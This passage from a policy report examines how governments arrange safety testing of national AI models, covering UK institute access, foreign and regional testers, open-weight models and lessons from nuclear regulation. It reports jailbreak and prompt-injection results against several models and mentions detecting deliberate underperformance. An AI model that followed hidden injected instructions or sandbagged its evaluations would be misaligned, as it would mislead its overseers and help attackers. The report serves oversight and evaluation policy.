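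Accounts of Anthropic's reasons differ. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* says the company gave the institute no explanation. The Greek news site Reporter.gr (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had initially limited the model to US-based organisations and was working with the American government to widen access.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies", and said this had been the policy with every new frontier model. According to Reporter.gr, a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

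Formally, the request only let the Americans test first, but it could work as a ban, because an American review that ends just before the launch leaves the British no time to test. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the request caused the exclusion from Mythos 5.1. That is possible if the request was made several weeks before Politico's report, but nobody has published its date.

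The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. In a speech the next day, Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He attributed this to recent talks with the American government and the laboratories, some of which took place at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

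His example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Gemini belongs to Google. Narayan did not list the other models, and ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express. The 17-day figure for the interruption matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives about six weeks, but it is unclear whether the institute has ever had access to that model.

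Better evidence about OpenAI came on 1 December with the Zero Energy results, which The Jakarta Post covered in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute had access to GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual safeguards, which the public does not, but it is unclear whether the institute tested the model before release.

Even early access to a model may come late. In a letter to the prime minister, published on 30 November, the institute's leaders warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them. Some may never be released. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the letter says that governments may therefore learn late what these systems can do.

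Narayan doesn't treat the October agreement as permanent. Asked whether it would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What changes when the owner wants the test

A government that seeks foreign help testing its own national model is in a much better position than Britain, which needed a private company to share a model and a foreign government to allow it. The UAE could give foreign testers Falcon's weights whenever it wanted, including during training, so they wouldn't have to wait for a nearly finished model. The US government would have no obvious say over a model the UAE trained from scratch, unless the UAE chose American testers.

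A country that has its national model tested by another country's institute still depends on a foreign government, though for testing rather than for the model itself. CAISI answers to the American commerce department and the British institute to British ministers, and either government could tell its testers to stop or to put its own priorities first. If a new frontier model arrived in the same week as the national one, testing of the national model would probably have to wait. The ministry would then have to delay the release or go ahead without testing.

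A good relationship is weak protection against losing access. Britain is one of America's closest allies, has a well-funded institute and had worked with the companies for years, yet it learned in September that it could lose access. Kazakhstan or Qatar would have less to bargain with. Britain needed a minister's lobbying and a royal gathering to restore its access, and most countries could not do the same.

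The US government reviews only closed models before release, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). A ministry that builds a national model on a new open-weight model from Meta or Nvidia therefore shouldn't assume that American officials have checked the base model, and should ask for a test of it as well as its own model.

### Skill and distance against secrets and politics

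The main reason to use foreign testers is their skill. A large institute already has the test questions, the simulated networks and people who know how to get the most out of a model. It also has results for many other models, so it can quickly tell whether a national model would give attackers any abilities that the models they can download don't.

Independence from the builder matters almost as much. A tester in London or Singapore would not answer to HUMAIN's chairman, as one inside SDAIA would, and South Korea could similarly get a second opinion from outside its science ministry. Foreign testers may not be neutral, though, if their own country sells rival models, as the United States does, or wants a defence contract from the country that asked for help.

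Foreign testers also learn things that the owner might prefer to keep secret from other countries. If a ministry uses the model for confidential work, the faults that testers find could help someone attack that ministry. Britain's institute works closely with the country's intelligence services, which improves its tests but may worry some owners who give it a model. Sharing a model trained on secret data is riskier still, since testers might get it to repeat some of that data.

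The drawbacks of letting another country's institute test a model depend heavily on whether the weights will be public. Anyone, including a hostile government, can look for faults in a published model, and a rival can publish an embarrassing report about it without permission. An owner that invites a friendly institute before release gives up little that it wouldn't soon lose anyway, and it learns about faults while it can still act on them. The case for inviting one is therefore strong for most of the European models.

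The Emirati and Korean security models are much harder cases, because a foreign agency would learn a lot by examining them. Their owners could keep the models on their own computers, let a few visiting testers use them there and hold back the most sensitive data. They might still decide that only their own staff should see the models, which would be a good reason to hire more staff.

Accountability is a more general weakness. If a British tester misses a danger in a Greek model, Greek voters can't remove the minister responsible, and their parliament can't summon the tester. Even Britain's own parliament has had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute, and a foreign committee is unlikely to find it easier. In September 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that the committee's request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for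 almost two months. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told de Zoete that the date the institute then offered fell in a recess.

A government that asks another country's institute to test a model has to answer for the test at home, so it needs at least a few staff who understand the full results.

### Three ways to arrange it

**A bilateral agreement** is the simplest arrangement, because two governments can sign one without waiting for anybody else. It could start with a single model. From the problems above, it should settle at least these points:

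- which dangers the testers will examine, and how long before release they get the model
- whether they receive the weights, and when they have to delete them
- who sees the full report, and how soon the owner learns of a serious finding
- whether either side can publish a summary if the other objects
- how much notice the testers' government has to give before it withdraws

The fourth point, publication, is the hardest to settle. An owner that can veto publication may suppress a bad result, while testers who can publish freely may use it to promote their own country's models. A reasonable compromise is to agree the form of the summary before the test and publish it after a fixed delay, removing only the dangerous details. A notice period wouldn't bind a government in a serious dispute, so a careful owner would also have a second institute in mind.

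**A regional institute** would let small countries share a team of testers. Paying the twelve-person team described earlier would cost about £1.7 million a year at British rates, or about £280,000 for each of the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council. A Gulf institute could become very good at testing models in Arabic, which the institute in London has less reason to do. But Saudi Arabia and the UAE are competing to lead the region in AI, and each would worry about showing its models to staff from the other. A regional institute might be easier to set up in Southeast Asia because Singapore already has experienced testers, though its neighbours would then be relying on Singapore.

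The EU AI Office comes closest to a working regional institute, but it also shows that a regional body can leave its members' national models untested. The founders of a new regional institute could avoid this by requiring it to test every member's national model, at least briefly.

**Mutual recognition** means that each government accepts the other's test results instead of repeating the test. Countries already do this in other fields, for example with laboratory calibrations and some inspections of medicine factories. One reason it would suit AI is that many national models share a base model.

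The joint exercises suggest that governments aren't ready for full recognition. If small differences in method can change a score, a model that passes in one country may fail in another. Governments could start by accrediting testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation service certify private testing firms to requirements that the AI Security Institute would help set. Their proposal is for the British market, but other governments could accept reports from the same firms.

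Politics may be a bigger obstacle than method. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference also wants countries to coordinate their safety evaluations and produce evidence that others can compare and review. But in September, Trump called the idea of global AI regulation a "globalist scheme", according to Reporter.gr. The United States and China therefore seem unlikely to recognize each other's danger tests for now, even if smaller countries do.

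Friendly governments could begin by recognising each other's evidence but reaching their own verdicts. The testing institute would share its settings, its Inspect records and as many of the questions as it safely could, and the receiving government would apply its own limits. A country with two or three good engineers could rerun a sample of the tests on its own copy of the model, which would cost little and reveal many honest mistakes. It would still have to trust the foreign testers' results on the questions they couldn't share, which for weapons are often the most important ones.

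## Independent testing of openly released national models

People who favour open release propose to publish a national model's weights so that universities, security firms and non-profit groups can test it without asking permission. This doesn't require a foreign institute's agreement. In January 2026, 43 of the 50 language-model projects in the Sovereign AI Index were open or due to become so, three were clearly closed, and the status of four was unclear. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that 26 of the 43 had permissive licences, eleven attached conditions such as a ban on commercial use, and six had only promised their weights. Outsiders could therefore download models from 37 projects, or 74 percent of the total.

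### What a tester can do with the weights

A downloaded copy of a model doesn't change, so two teams can be sure they are testing the same thing. They can't be sure of this when they use an interface, because the developer can change the model or its filters at any time. If two teams put the same questions to a downloaded copy with the same settings and get very different scores, they know to look for a mistake in the method. The developer also can't limit how many questions they ask or close a researcher's account for asking about nerve agents.

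Testers can also train a copy of a model further. If the model does badly on a set of chemistry questions, for example, they can train the copy on a few dozen similar questions with correct answers, then give it new ones. If its score jumps, the ability was probably there already and the first test missed it. If the score rises only after a lot of training, they have probably taught the model something new. Either result also suggests how much work an attacker would have to do.

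Testers who have a model's weights can record the numbers it computes internally as it answers. They can then look for patterns, such as a difference between questions it can't answer and questions it gets wrong on purpose. This method is still experimental and less dependable than the other two.

Some national developers publish much more than the weights. In November 2026 the Emirati university MBZUAI released K2-Horizon, a family of six models. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the release includes 380 checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training), 21.6 terabytes of training data and the code. With these, a researcher could find out roughly when a worrying ability appeared and which data might have caused it. The largest model is 758 gigabytes and needs a server with several expensive chips, but the 7-billion-parameter model is 18 gigabytes and fits on a good home computer.

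Outside testers usually get far less access to closed models than to openly released ones. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google gave outside testers several weeks with an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro through an interface, and they didn't test the released version. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) concludes that testers with only an interface, little information and little time can provide no more than basic assurance.

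### Outside tests of five national models

The table lists the outside safety tests that a search found for five national models. The search could easily have missed a small study, especially one in another language.

| Model | Outside danger tests | Outside tests of safeguards | Developer's own safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think (UAE) | None found | A security researcher, September 2025 | Refusals, jailbreaks, leaks of private data |
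| Falcon (UAE) | None found | None found | Not established |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | By three invited organisations, before the release of version 1.5 | None found apart from those | Bias, toxicity, jailbreaks |
| K-EXAONE (South Korea) | None published; the government's institute did a safety evaluation | University study of an older, smaller EXAONE | 226 items on Korean issues |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | None found | None found | Not established |

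Çıtak (2025) reported in *UAE's new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release* that a researcher at the security company Adversa AI found a weakness in K2 Think's safeguards within hours of its release on 9 September. The developers' own tests, reported in *K2-Think* (2025), had already found a weakness in recognising cyber and physical risks, despite near-perfect scores on four of seven tests of refusing high-risk requests. These findings concern whether the model refuses requests, not how much it could help an attacker who has removed the refusals.

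The older EXAONE appears in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, the closest thing to an academic survey of national models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in six languages. Their definition of "sovereign" was looser than the one here and included Alibaba's Qwen. Most of their work was about culture. On questions about Korea, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 88 percent right and Naver's HyperCLOVA X 72 percent.

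Chae and colleagues also combined each of ten harmful requests with 75 known jailbreak prompts, for 750 attempts per model. The jailbreaks worked on the small Llama 3 in 15.6 percent of attempts, and on models from smaller companies with mainly domestic users in 32.2 to 73.6 percent. A Thai and a Nordic model, both built on that same Llama, were two to three times as vulnerable as Llama. This is good evidence that adapting a model to a language can weaken its safeguards. But the requests covered crime, abuse, hate speech, self-harm and disputed history, so the study doesn't test how dangerous the models are. It mentions Falcon and SEA-LION but tested neither. As far as Chae and colleagues knew in late 2025, nobody had compared sovereign models across countries before.

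Capability rankings are easier to find, at least for the Korean models, but they don't replace a danger test.

### The Swiss exception

Apertus is the only one of the five models whose developers have publicly described a danger test carried out by outsiders. For the first version, in September 2025, the developers themselves ran standard tests of bias, toxicity and jailbreaks. *Apertus* (2025) reports that this version did worse than most other fully open models on one well-known jailbreak test.

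Testing of Apertus went much further with version 1.5 in October 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that three organisations received early access: Spiez Laboratory, which covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus, and the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland. They tested versions that did not refuse requests, and their results informed the decision to release the models. Switzerland was therefore able to test its national model for dangers without an AI safety institute, mainly by using specialists it already employed.

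The published account is an appendix of about three pages. It covers nine subjects, from weapons and hacking to health advice and defamation, which leaves little room to explain how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Even so, no other country in the records has published as much about its own model.

The three organisations tested Apertus at the developers' invitation before the public could download it, so their tests did not depend on its open release. Oman could arrange the same for its closed model, though a team that publishes all its data may well be more willing to invite criticism. Releasing a model and waiting for volunteers to test it has so far produced no danger test of any of the five.

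### K2-Horizon

K2-Horizon is a harder case than its predecessors because it is much closer to the best open models. Its largest version has about 375 billion parameters. The developers compared it with four open-weight models from about the same time, including GLM-5.2, and it came first or second on most tests of coding and tool use. Skill at coding is close enough to skill at hacking to justify a full cyber evaluation.

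K2-Horizon's developers tested its safety at length. In conversation, the largest model scored 0.976 out of 1 for refusing openly harmful requests. It did much worse as an agent with access to files, a browser and a command line. It fully refused 47 percent of 254 malicious tasks and gave help that an attacker could use in about 42 percent. GLM-5.2 gave such help in 28 percent and Kimi K3 in 35 percent. When a web page or file contained hidden malicious instructions, K2-Horizon fully refused in one of 40 cases. In the launch document, the developers advise against letting it work unattended or with broad authority.

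They also state that their tests did not cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No compute threshold is likely to require anyone to test for this. The largest model uses about 23.6 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so its main training took roughly 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the European threshold.

Outsiders had only a few weeks to examine K2-Horizon before the end of 2026, so the lack of outside tests proves little yet. The model will be a good test of the argument for openness, because few developers have given researchers so much material.

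### How independent evaluators choose models

The best-known independent evaluators concentrate on the leading companies. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI compared the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists both METR and FAR.AI among one developer's outside testers, along with SecureBio, Apollo Research, Gray Swan and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular).

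Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, runs a broader monitoring platform that tracks models from 15 leading developers for hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found open-weight and closed models broadly similar in capability and safety, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* names only American and Chinese developers and model families. The unnamed models could include a national model from a smaller country, but the platform's selection rule makes that unlikely.

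*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what models know about dangerous chemistry and biology, how well they resist persistent attempts to extract that knowledge, and how usable their answers are. The team, from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, chose twelve commercial models from four families, including Claude, DeepSeek and GPT, although universities might be expected to test a wider range of models because they don't depend on AI companies for customers.

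None of these lists includes a national model, so the suspicion that such models are neglected looks right, at least for danger tests, though the sample is small and some evaluators don't publish all their work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including two that build national models, the Emirati company G42 and South Korea's Naver, but it covers only what the companies have promised and doesn't test their models.

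Much of this neglect is sensible. A non-profit with a few dozen staff does more good by finding a flaw in a model with hundreds of millions of users than in one used mostly to translate government forms. Google uses a similar rule for its own products. Its outside testers review the most capable models with the largest jumps in ability, and they hadn't tested the smaller Flash models when Google published the Gemini 2.5 report. K2 Think drew attention at once, perhaps because its developers claimed it rivalled much larger models. A modest national model is likely to get very little attention if its developers make no such claim.

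The neglect would be easy to reduce, because much of the work is reusable. Jin and colleagues designed their tests so that others can apply them to new subjects, and the same tests could be run on Apertus or K2-Horizon. The researchers found that their automated grader ranked models in much the same order as three human experts did, but gave scores about 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale. Such a grader is therefore poorly suited to measuring how dangerous a model is in absolute terms, and more useful for comparing a national model with its base model.

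### What happens after a finding

Volunteers usually get the weights on the same day as everyone else, so a bad result comes too late to recall the model. UK AISI points out that people can also run their copies on private systems where nobody can monitor them. Apertus 1.5 offers a partial remedy by requiring users to accept a policy before they download the model, after which the developers can send them updates. But its licence lets users share copies with people who never saw the policy, and criminals are unlikely to install a safer version.

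National models now come out in series, so even a late finding from a careful test can help developers improve the next version. They then have to test that version too, because it may be worse in other ways. K2-Horizon, for example, refuses far fewer harmless requests than the university's previous model, but it scores lower on resisting jailbreaks, at 0.918 compared with 0.967.

Outsiders also lack a government's secret intelligence on who might misuse a model and how. A university team relying only on published terrorism research might test the model thoroughly on the wrong step of an attack.

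If a paper showed that a free model can help with a specific weapon, attackers would learn which model to download. Jin and colleagues keep their most sensitive questions and answers under controlled access. A government institute can share sensitive findings privately with officials and companies, as AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes, but a volunteer may have no way to do so. If a researcher reports a problem privately and the ministry does nothing, the public never learns of it. Publishing would put pressure on the ministry but would also publicize the flaw.

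Usually nobody has to act on what independent testers find. A regulator may have powers in some cases, but a professor who emails a ministry about its language model has no right to a reply. A government could fix this cheaply by naming a contact for confidential reports and setting a response deadline in the developer's grant.

### Paying for outside tests before the release

Even with all these limits, a state arguably doesn't need its own testers. It can hire independent ones before it publishes the weights, as the Swiss developers more or less did. The question is what the state would have to provide.

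Access should be the easy part of testing, since the government can require it as a condition of funding. The testers need the weights of the version that will be released, a copy that doesn't refuse requests, and enough time. They also need information that the weights don't contain. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists, among other things, which dual-use subjects were in the training data, what the safety training covered, and the results of earlier internal tests. The makers of Apertus and K2-Horizon publish much of this anyway, but a developer that keeps its data secret would have to make an exception for the testers.

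The cost of testing depends on how much certainty the government wants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a test at the top of the range. In a controlled setting before the model's release, 527 non-specialists wrote attack plans covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 67 specialists assessed the plans. Hardly any national model would justify a test of that size today. For most, a short screen with specialists on call would be enough.

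A ministry may struggle to find good testers and keep them independent. The organisations on the Future of Life Institute's list already work for the largest companies, so a ministry might have to book them months ahead. A contractor that hopes for repeat business also has a reason to be lenient. The contract should come from an office with no stake in the model, and the fee shouldn't depend on the result. The contractor should be able to publish a summary even if the ministry dislikes it. The Future of Life Institute notes that in at least one company's arrangement, evaluators can publish independently only after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted their work.

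The government also still needs a few capable staff to choose the tests and check the contractor's work, and these staff are in effect part of a testing body of its own. Because the weights are open, any university can rerun the published part of the contractor's tests on the same model after its release, which gives a contractor who knows this a good reason to be careful.

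## The nuclear rule that a regulator comes before a reactor

A country that wants its first nuclear power station is supposed to have a regulator before it orders the reactor. People who think a state must be able to test AI models before it builds them can cite this rule. Like most governments with national models, nuclear newcomers are adopting a technology that others developed. The strength of the comparison depends on what the rule requires and how closely countries follow it.

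### Guidance, treaty and review missions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and sets safety standards for it, but it doesn't license anything. The IAEA's *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024) divides a country's preparations for its first nuclear plant into three phases. In Phase 1, the government studies nuclear power and decides whether to go ahead. In Phase 2, it gets ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract. Phase 3 runs from the contract until the country is ready to operate the plant. For a large plant, the three phases take at least 10 to 15 years.

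In each phase, the country works through the same 19 issues, including the electricity grid, radioactive waste, emergency plans and the regulator. The government should set up the regulator early in Phase 2. By the end of that phase, the regulator should have enough competent staff to license a site, assess a design and oversee construction. It should also have issued any regulations that could affect the choice of reactor, so that suppliers know what they have to build. The regulator should therefore come before the contract, years before there is a reactor.

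A more detailed safety guide, the IAEA's *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme*, lists 197 actions, 15 of them about the regulatory framework. During Phase 1, before the government has decided to build anything, it should identify the regulator's future senior managers so they can start learning the job. The regulator should be functionally separate from anyone who promotes the nuclear industry, including other parts of the government that do so.

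Planning a power station doesn't by itself bind a country to follow either document. The Milestones guidance is expert opinion, and the agency says it doesn't represent a consensus of its member states. The safety guide reflects an international consensus, but its recommendations use "should", while the agency's higher-level requirements use "shall". Even those requirements bind only the agency and states carrying out operations with its help, unless a country adopts them in its own law or a treaty contains similar duties.

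The binding part of the rule is in the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994). Article 8 requires each party to have a regulatory body with adequate authority, competence, money and staff. It also requires "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Article 8 has no deadline for creating the regulator, but Article 14 requires a safety assessment before construction, reviewed under the regulator's authority. A party therefore can't lawfully start building without a regulator, though it could sign the reactor contract before setting one up.

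Enforcement of the convention is mild, with no fines or inspectors. The convention had 95 parties in April 2024, according to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024). They report on their own compliance, question each other's reports and normally meet every three years for confidential debates. Parties that disagree about what the convention means have to consult each other.

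A country can also ask the agency for a review mission, in which agency staff and outside experts examine all 19 issues. According to the IAEA, they read the country's self-evaluation, interview officials and make recommendations, and a follow-up mission comes 18 to 30 months later. An agency official told Nuclear Engineering International that the mission isn't a regulatory review. A separate service examines the regulator. A country can ignore the advice, though the agency suggests suppliers may find such assessments useful when they judge a customer.

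### The Emirates: in the right order, but only just

The United Arab Emirates is the usual success story. The government published its nuclear policy in April 2008. That year William Travers, a former senior official at the American nuclear regulator, began setting up an Emirati one, according to MEED's *William Travers* (2013). The law that created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) dates from 23 September 2009, according to the IAEA's review of the regulator (2011), though news reports at the time gave 4 October. The Belfer Center's *Independent regulator to monitor UAE nuclear power* describes FANR's power to halt work on the country's nuclear plant and to decide whether it could start up.

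At the end of 2009, about three months after the law, the state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) signed a contract for four reactors with a consortium led by the Korean utility KEPCO. Choosing a supplier for four reactors takes longer than that, so the bidding had almost certainly begun before the regulator, FANR, existed. In a presentation, FANR acknowledges that it had to act quickly to keep pace with the industry's "fast track approach".

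FANR caught up before construction began. On 17 July 2012, after an 18-month review, it licensed the construction of the first two reactors at Barakah. According to slides published by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, more than 200 FANR staff and international experts spent over 150 person-years on the 9,000-page application, equivalent to about 100 people working full time for the 18 months. By comparison, South Korea's six AI evaluators had about eight person-years for 42 models.

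According to Nuclear Engineering International, FANR published its own safety evaluation and asked ENEC to assess the lessons of the 2011 Fukushima accident, and that assessment led to design changes. The first reactor was due to supply electricity in 2017, but FANR didn't license it to operate until February 2020, partly because the operator's staff needed more time to prepare.

FANR relied heavily on foreigners. At one point, 77 of its 202 employees were from abroad, according to NS Energy. In its operations division, foreigners made up 63 of 146 staff, or 43 percent. FANR has since grown to 254 employees, 76 percent of them Emirati (Rasheed, *76% of UAE’s nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis*). That still leaves about 60 foreigners, so even a rich country with a clear training plan needed outsiders for well over a decade.

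Korean institutions also helped. Korea had already licensed the reactor design and was building it at home. FANR has worked with Korean partners on its regulatory framework, licensing and training since 2010, according to Aletihad (2025). It has also paid for employees to study at the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, according to Khaleej Times' *Young Emirati experts ensure future of nuclear energy sector*. But Korean officials had a national interest in the sale, because the Korean state controls KEPCO. FANR also had American expertise, and it carried out inspections in South Korea and the United States, according to a factsheet from ENEC.

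### Turkey: building before separation

Turkey followed the rule much less closely. In May 2010 it signed an agreement with Russia for the state company Rosatom to build and own four reactors at Akkuyu, on the Mediterranean coast. The Turkish Atomic Energy Authority regulated nuclear safety, but it also carried out nuclear research and promoted nuclear technology. Turkey set up a separate regulator only in July 2018.

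| | United Arab Emirates | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or agreement for the reactors | December 2009 | May 2010 |
| Regulator separate from promotion | September 2009 | July 2018 |
| First construction licence | July 2012 | April 2018 |

Turkey created a separate regulator eight years after the agreement and three months after the first construction licence. It already had a regulator before construction began, so the problem was that regulator's lack of independence more than the order of events. But Turkey had been a party to the convention since the 1990s, and neither Article 8 nor Rosatom prevented construction from starting without a separate regulator.

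The IAEA acknowledges that regulators in some countries have fallen behind the rest of the programme. The first countries to develop nuclear power didn't follow the rule either. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975. Governments drew up the convention only after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

This history doesn't clearly favour either side of the AI debate. Those who want testers first can say that governments learned the rule from disasters such as Chernobyl and shouldn't need a comparable AI disaster before applying it to AI. Those who would build first can reply that the rule became practical only once engineers understood reactors well.

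### What AI testers could copy

Most proposals to apply nuclear institutions to AI concern international control. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI might eventually need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect systems. Nobody appears to have applied the regulator-first rule to national AI models, so the comparison is this report's own.

The regulator's independence from the promoter is the part of the nuclear rule that carries over best to AI, because officials can be as attached to a language model as to a reactor. The safety guide's standard would rule out the arrangement in South Korea, where the science ministry both funds the national models and oversees the testers. It would also rule out the Emirati Cyber Security Council certifying a model that it helped to build. A state can own the builder and still keep the regulator separate,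 as the Emirates did when it set up both its nuclear regulator, FANR, and its nuclear company, ENEC.

An AI tester could be fully independent and still have no effect without the power to block a model. FANR could refuse a licence, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute can't stop a release.

Hiring staff before the hazard exists also makes sense for AI, but the timetable is much shorter. A nuclear newcomer typically has three to seven years for Phase 2. South Korea eliminated the first teams from its contest seven months after launching it. No government could build a regulator like FANR in that time, but it could hire the twelve-person team described earlier if it started when ministers first discussed a model. The IAEA already worries that small modular reactors, which are quicker to build, will leave regulators less time.

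The easiest step to copy is writing the safety rules before inviting bids. For AI, the government could add a few pages to the call for proposals, stating which dangers testers will examine, what access they need and which results would delay a release. South Korea's pass-or-fail rule on foreign components could serve as a template.

Help from the vendor's regulator is harder to get for AI models than for reactors. When FANR began its review, Korea had already assessed the same reactor design. A ministry that builds on Llama or Qwen has no equivalent assessment to use, because no regulator had to license the base model. It may find some test results from an institute and whatever the developer chose to publish. The safety guide also warns that a country which adopts the vendor state's rules will have to reconcile two systems if it later buys from another vendor. A ministry that switches from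 Llama to Qwen would have a similar problem with any test results it had relied on.

Outside review could start soon and wouldn't need a treaty. The Network could send a few experienced testers to a new institute for a week to check its staff, independence, access and methods, then return about two years later. The seven facts in the country record would work as a first checklist. Such a visit would make it harder for a government to present an institute with no testers as a working one. It wouldn't show whether a particular model was dangerous, just as the IAEA's infrastructure missions don't license reactors.

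### Where a model is unlike a reactor

A reactor stays on its site, so the regulator can order the operator to shut it down if inspectors find a fault after it starts up. FANR had carried out more than 380 inspections by the time of ENEC's factsheet, and inspections continue for as long as the plant runs. Much of this work has no counterpart for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

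The check before release therefore matters even more for an open-weight model than for a reactor. A closed model on government servers is more like a reactor, because the government can switch it off.

The bigger difference is that people agree a large reactor is dangerous but disagree about whether a national model behind the frontier adds any danger. A reactor can contaminate a region if enough goes wrong, and engineers know the main ways this can happen, so nobody has to prove the danger before hiring a regulator. For a national model, the point of testing is to find out whether there is a danger. Someone who thinks ALIA or Minerva is harmless can therefore accept the nuclear rule and still deny that it applies to that model.

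A regulator with a couple of hundred staff costs little compared with four large reactors. But at €60,000 a person, a staff the size of FANR's would cost about €15 million a year, more than the total the Dutch government announced for GPT-NL.

Hospital radiation equipment is a better comparison for weak AI models than a reactor is. The IAEA's requirements for a government safety framework apply to everything from a single radiation source to a nuclear power programme. Many countries have a small body that checks medical and industrial sources long before they consider a reactor. If a country later chooses nuclear power, it can expand this body. That may use scarce staff more efficiently than starting a new one, although regulating a power station is far more complex.

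A government with a modest language model could do the same by starting with a small team that runs short screens, then expanding it before funding anything near the frontier. South Korea is already at the second stage because its ministry plans a frontier programme and a specialised security model.

### Who could enforce the order

No treaty requires a government to have AI testers before it builds a model. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI comes closest, because it requires its parties to set up independent oversight bodies with the powers, expertise and resources they need. But it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't require anyone to test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking.

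A few companies sell large nuclear reactors, and their governments usually have a say in exports. In principle, a supplier could refuse to sell until the customer had a proper regulator. Turkey's Akkuyu plant shows that a supplier may not insist on this, particularly if its government wants the deal.

Chip exporters are the obvious AI equivalent. A frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips, and American companies design most of them. Nvidia has no commercial reason to turn a customer away, so the US government would have to impose the condition through export licences. It already attaches conditions to chip exports to the Gulf, mainly to keep the chips from unauthorised users. It could also require an independent testing body for any very large cluster used to train models.

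This condition has several problems. Chips are general-purpose, so the same cluster may serve hospitals one month and train a model the next. The condition would do little about small models or further training of existing ones, which need far fewer chips. It would also lose much of its force once the chips were installed, and customers could turn to Chinese suppliers. The United States would be demanding something of others that it doesn't require of its own developers, whose testing before release is voluntary. Governments that started building models because they feared an American "kill switch" would probably see the condition as another one.

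Cloud providers are better placed in one respect, because they keep control of the chips. They can see roughly how much computing a customer uses and cut off one who breaks the terms. They could also require proof of independent testing before a very large training run. But a provider that did this alone would risk losing customers to less demanding rivals, so the requirement would work only if the main providers adopted it together or a government imposed it on all of them.

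Public supercomputing centres look more promising. They train several of Europe's national models and already decide which projects get time on their machines. A centre could require a short screen for dangerous capabilities as a condition of a large allocation. It doesn't need to make a sale, and its own government or the EU would set the condition, rather than Washington.

The government paying for the model also has more leverage over its developer than over any foreign supplier, because it can hold back the last part of a grant until an independent tester has reported. The ministry that promotes the model should not decide whether that condition has been met, for the same reason that Article 8 separates nuclear promotion from regulation. A parliament could attach the condition when it votes on the money and have the finance ministry or the national audit office check it.
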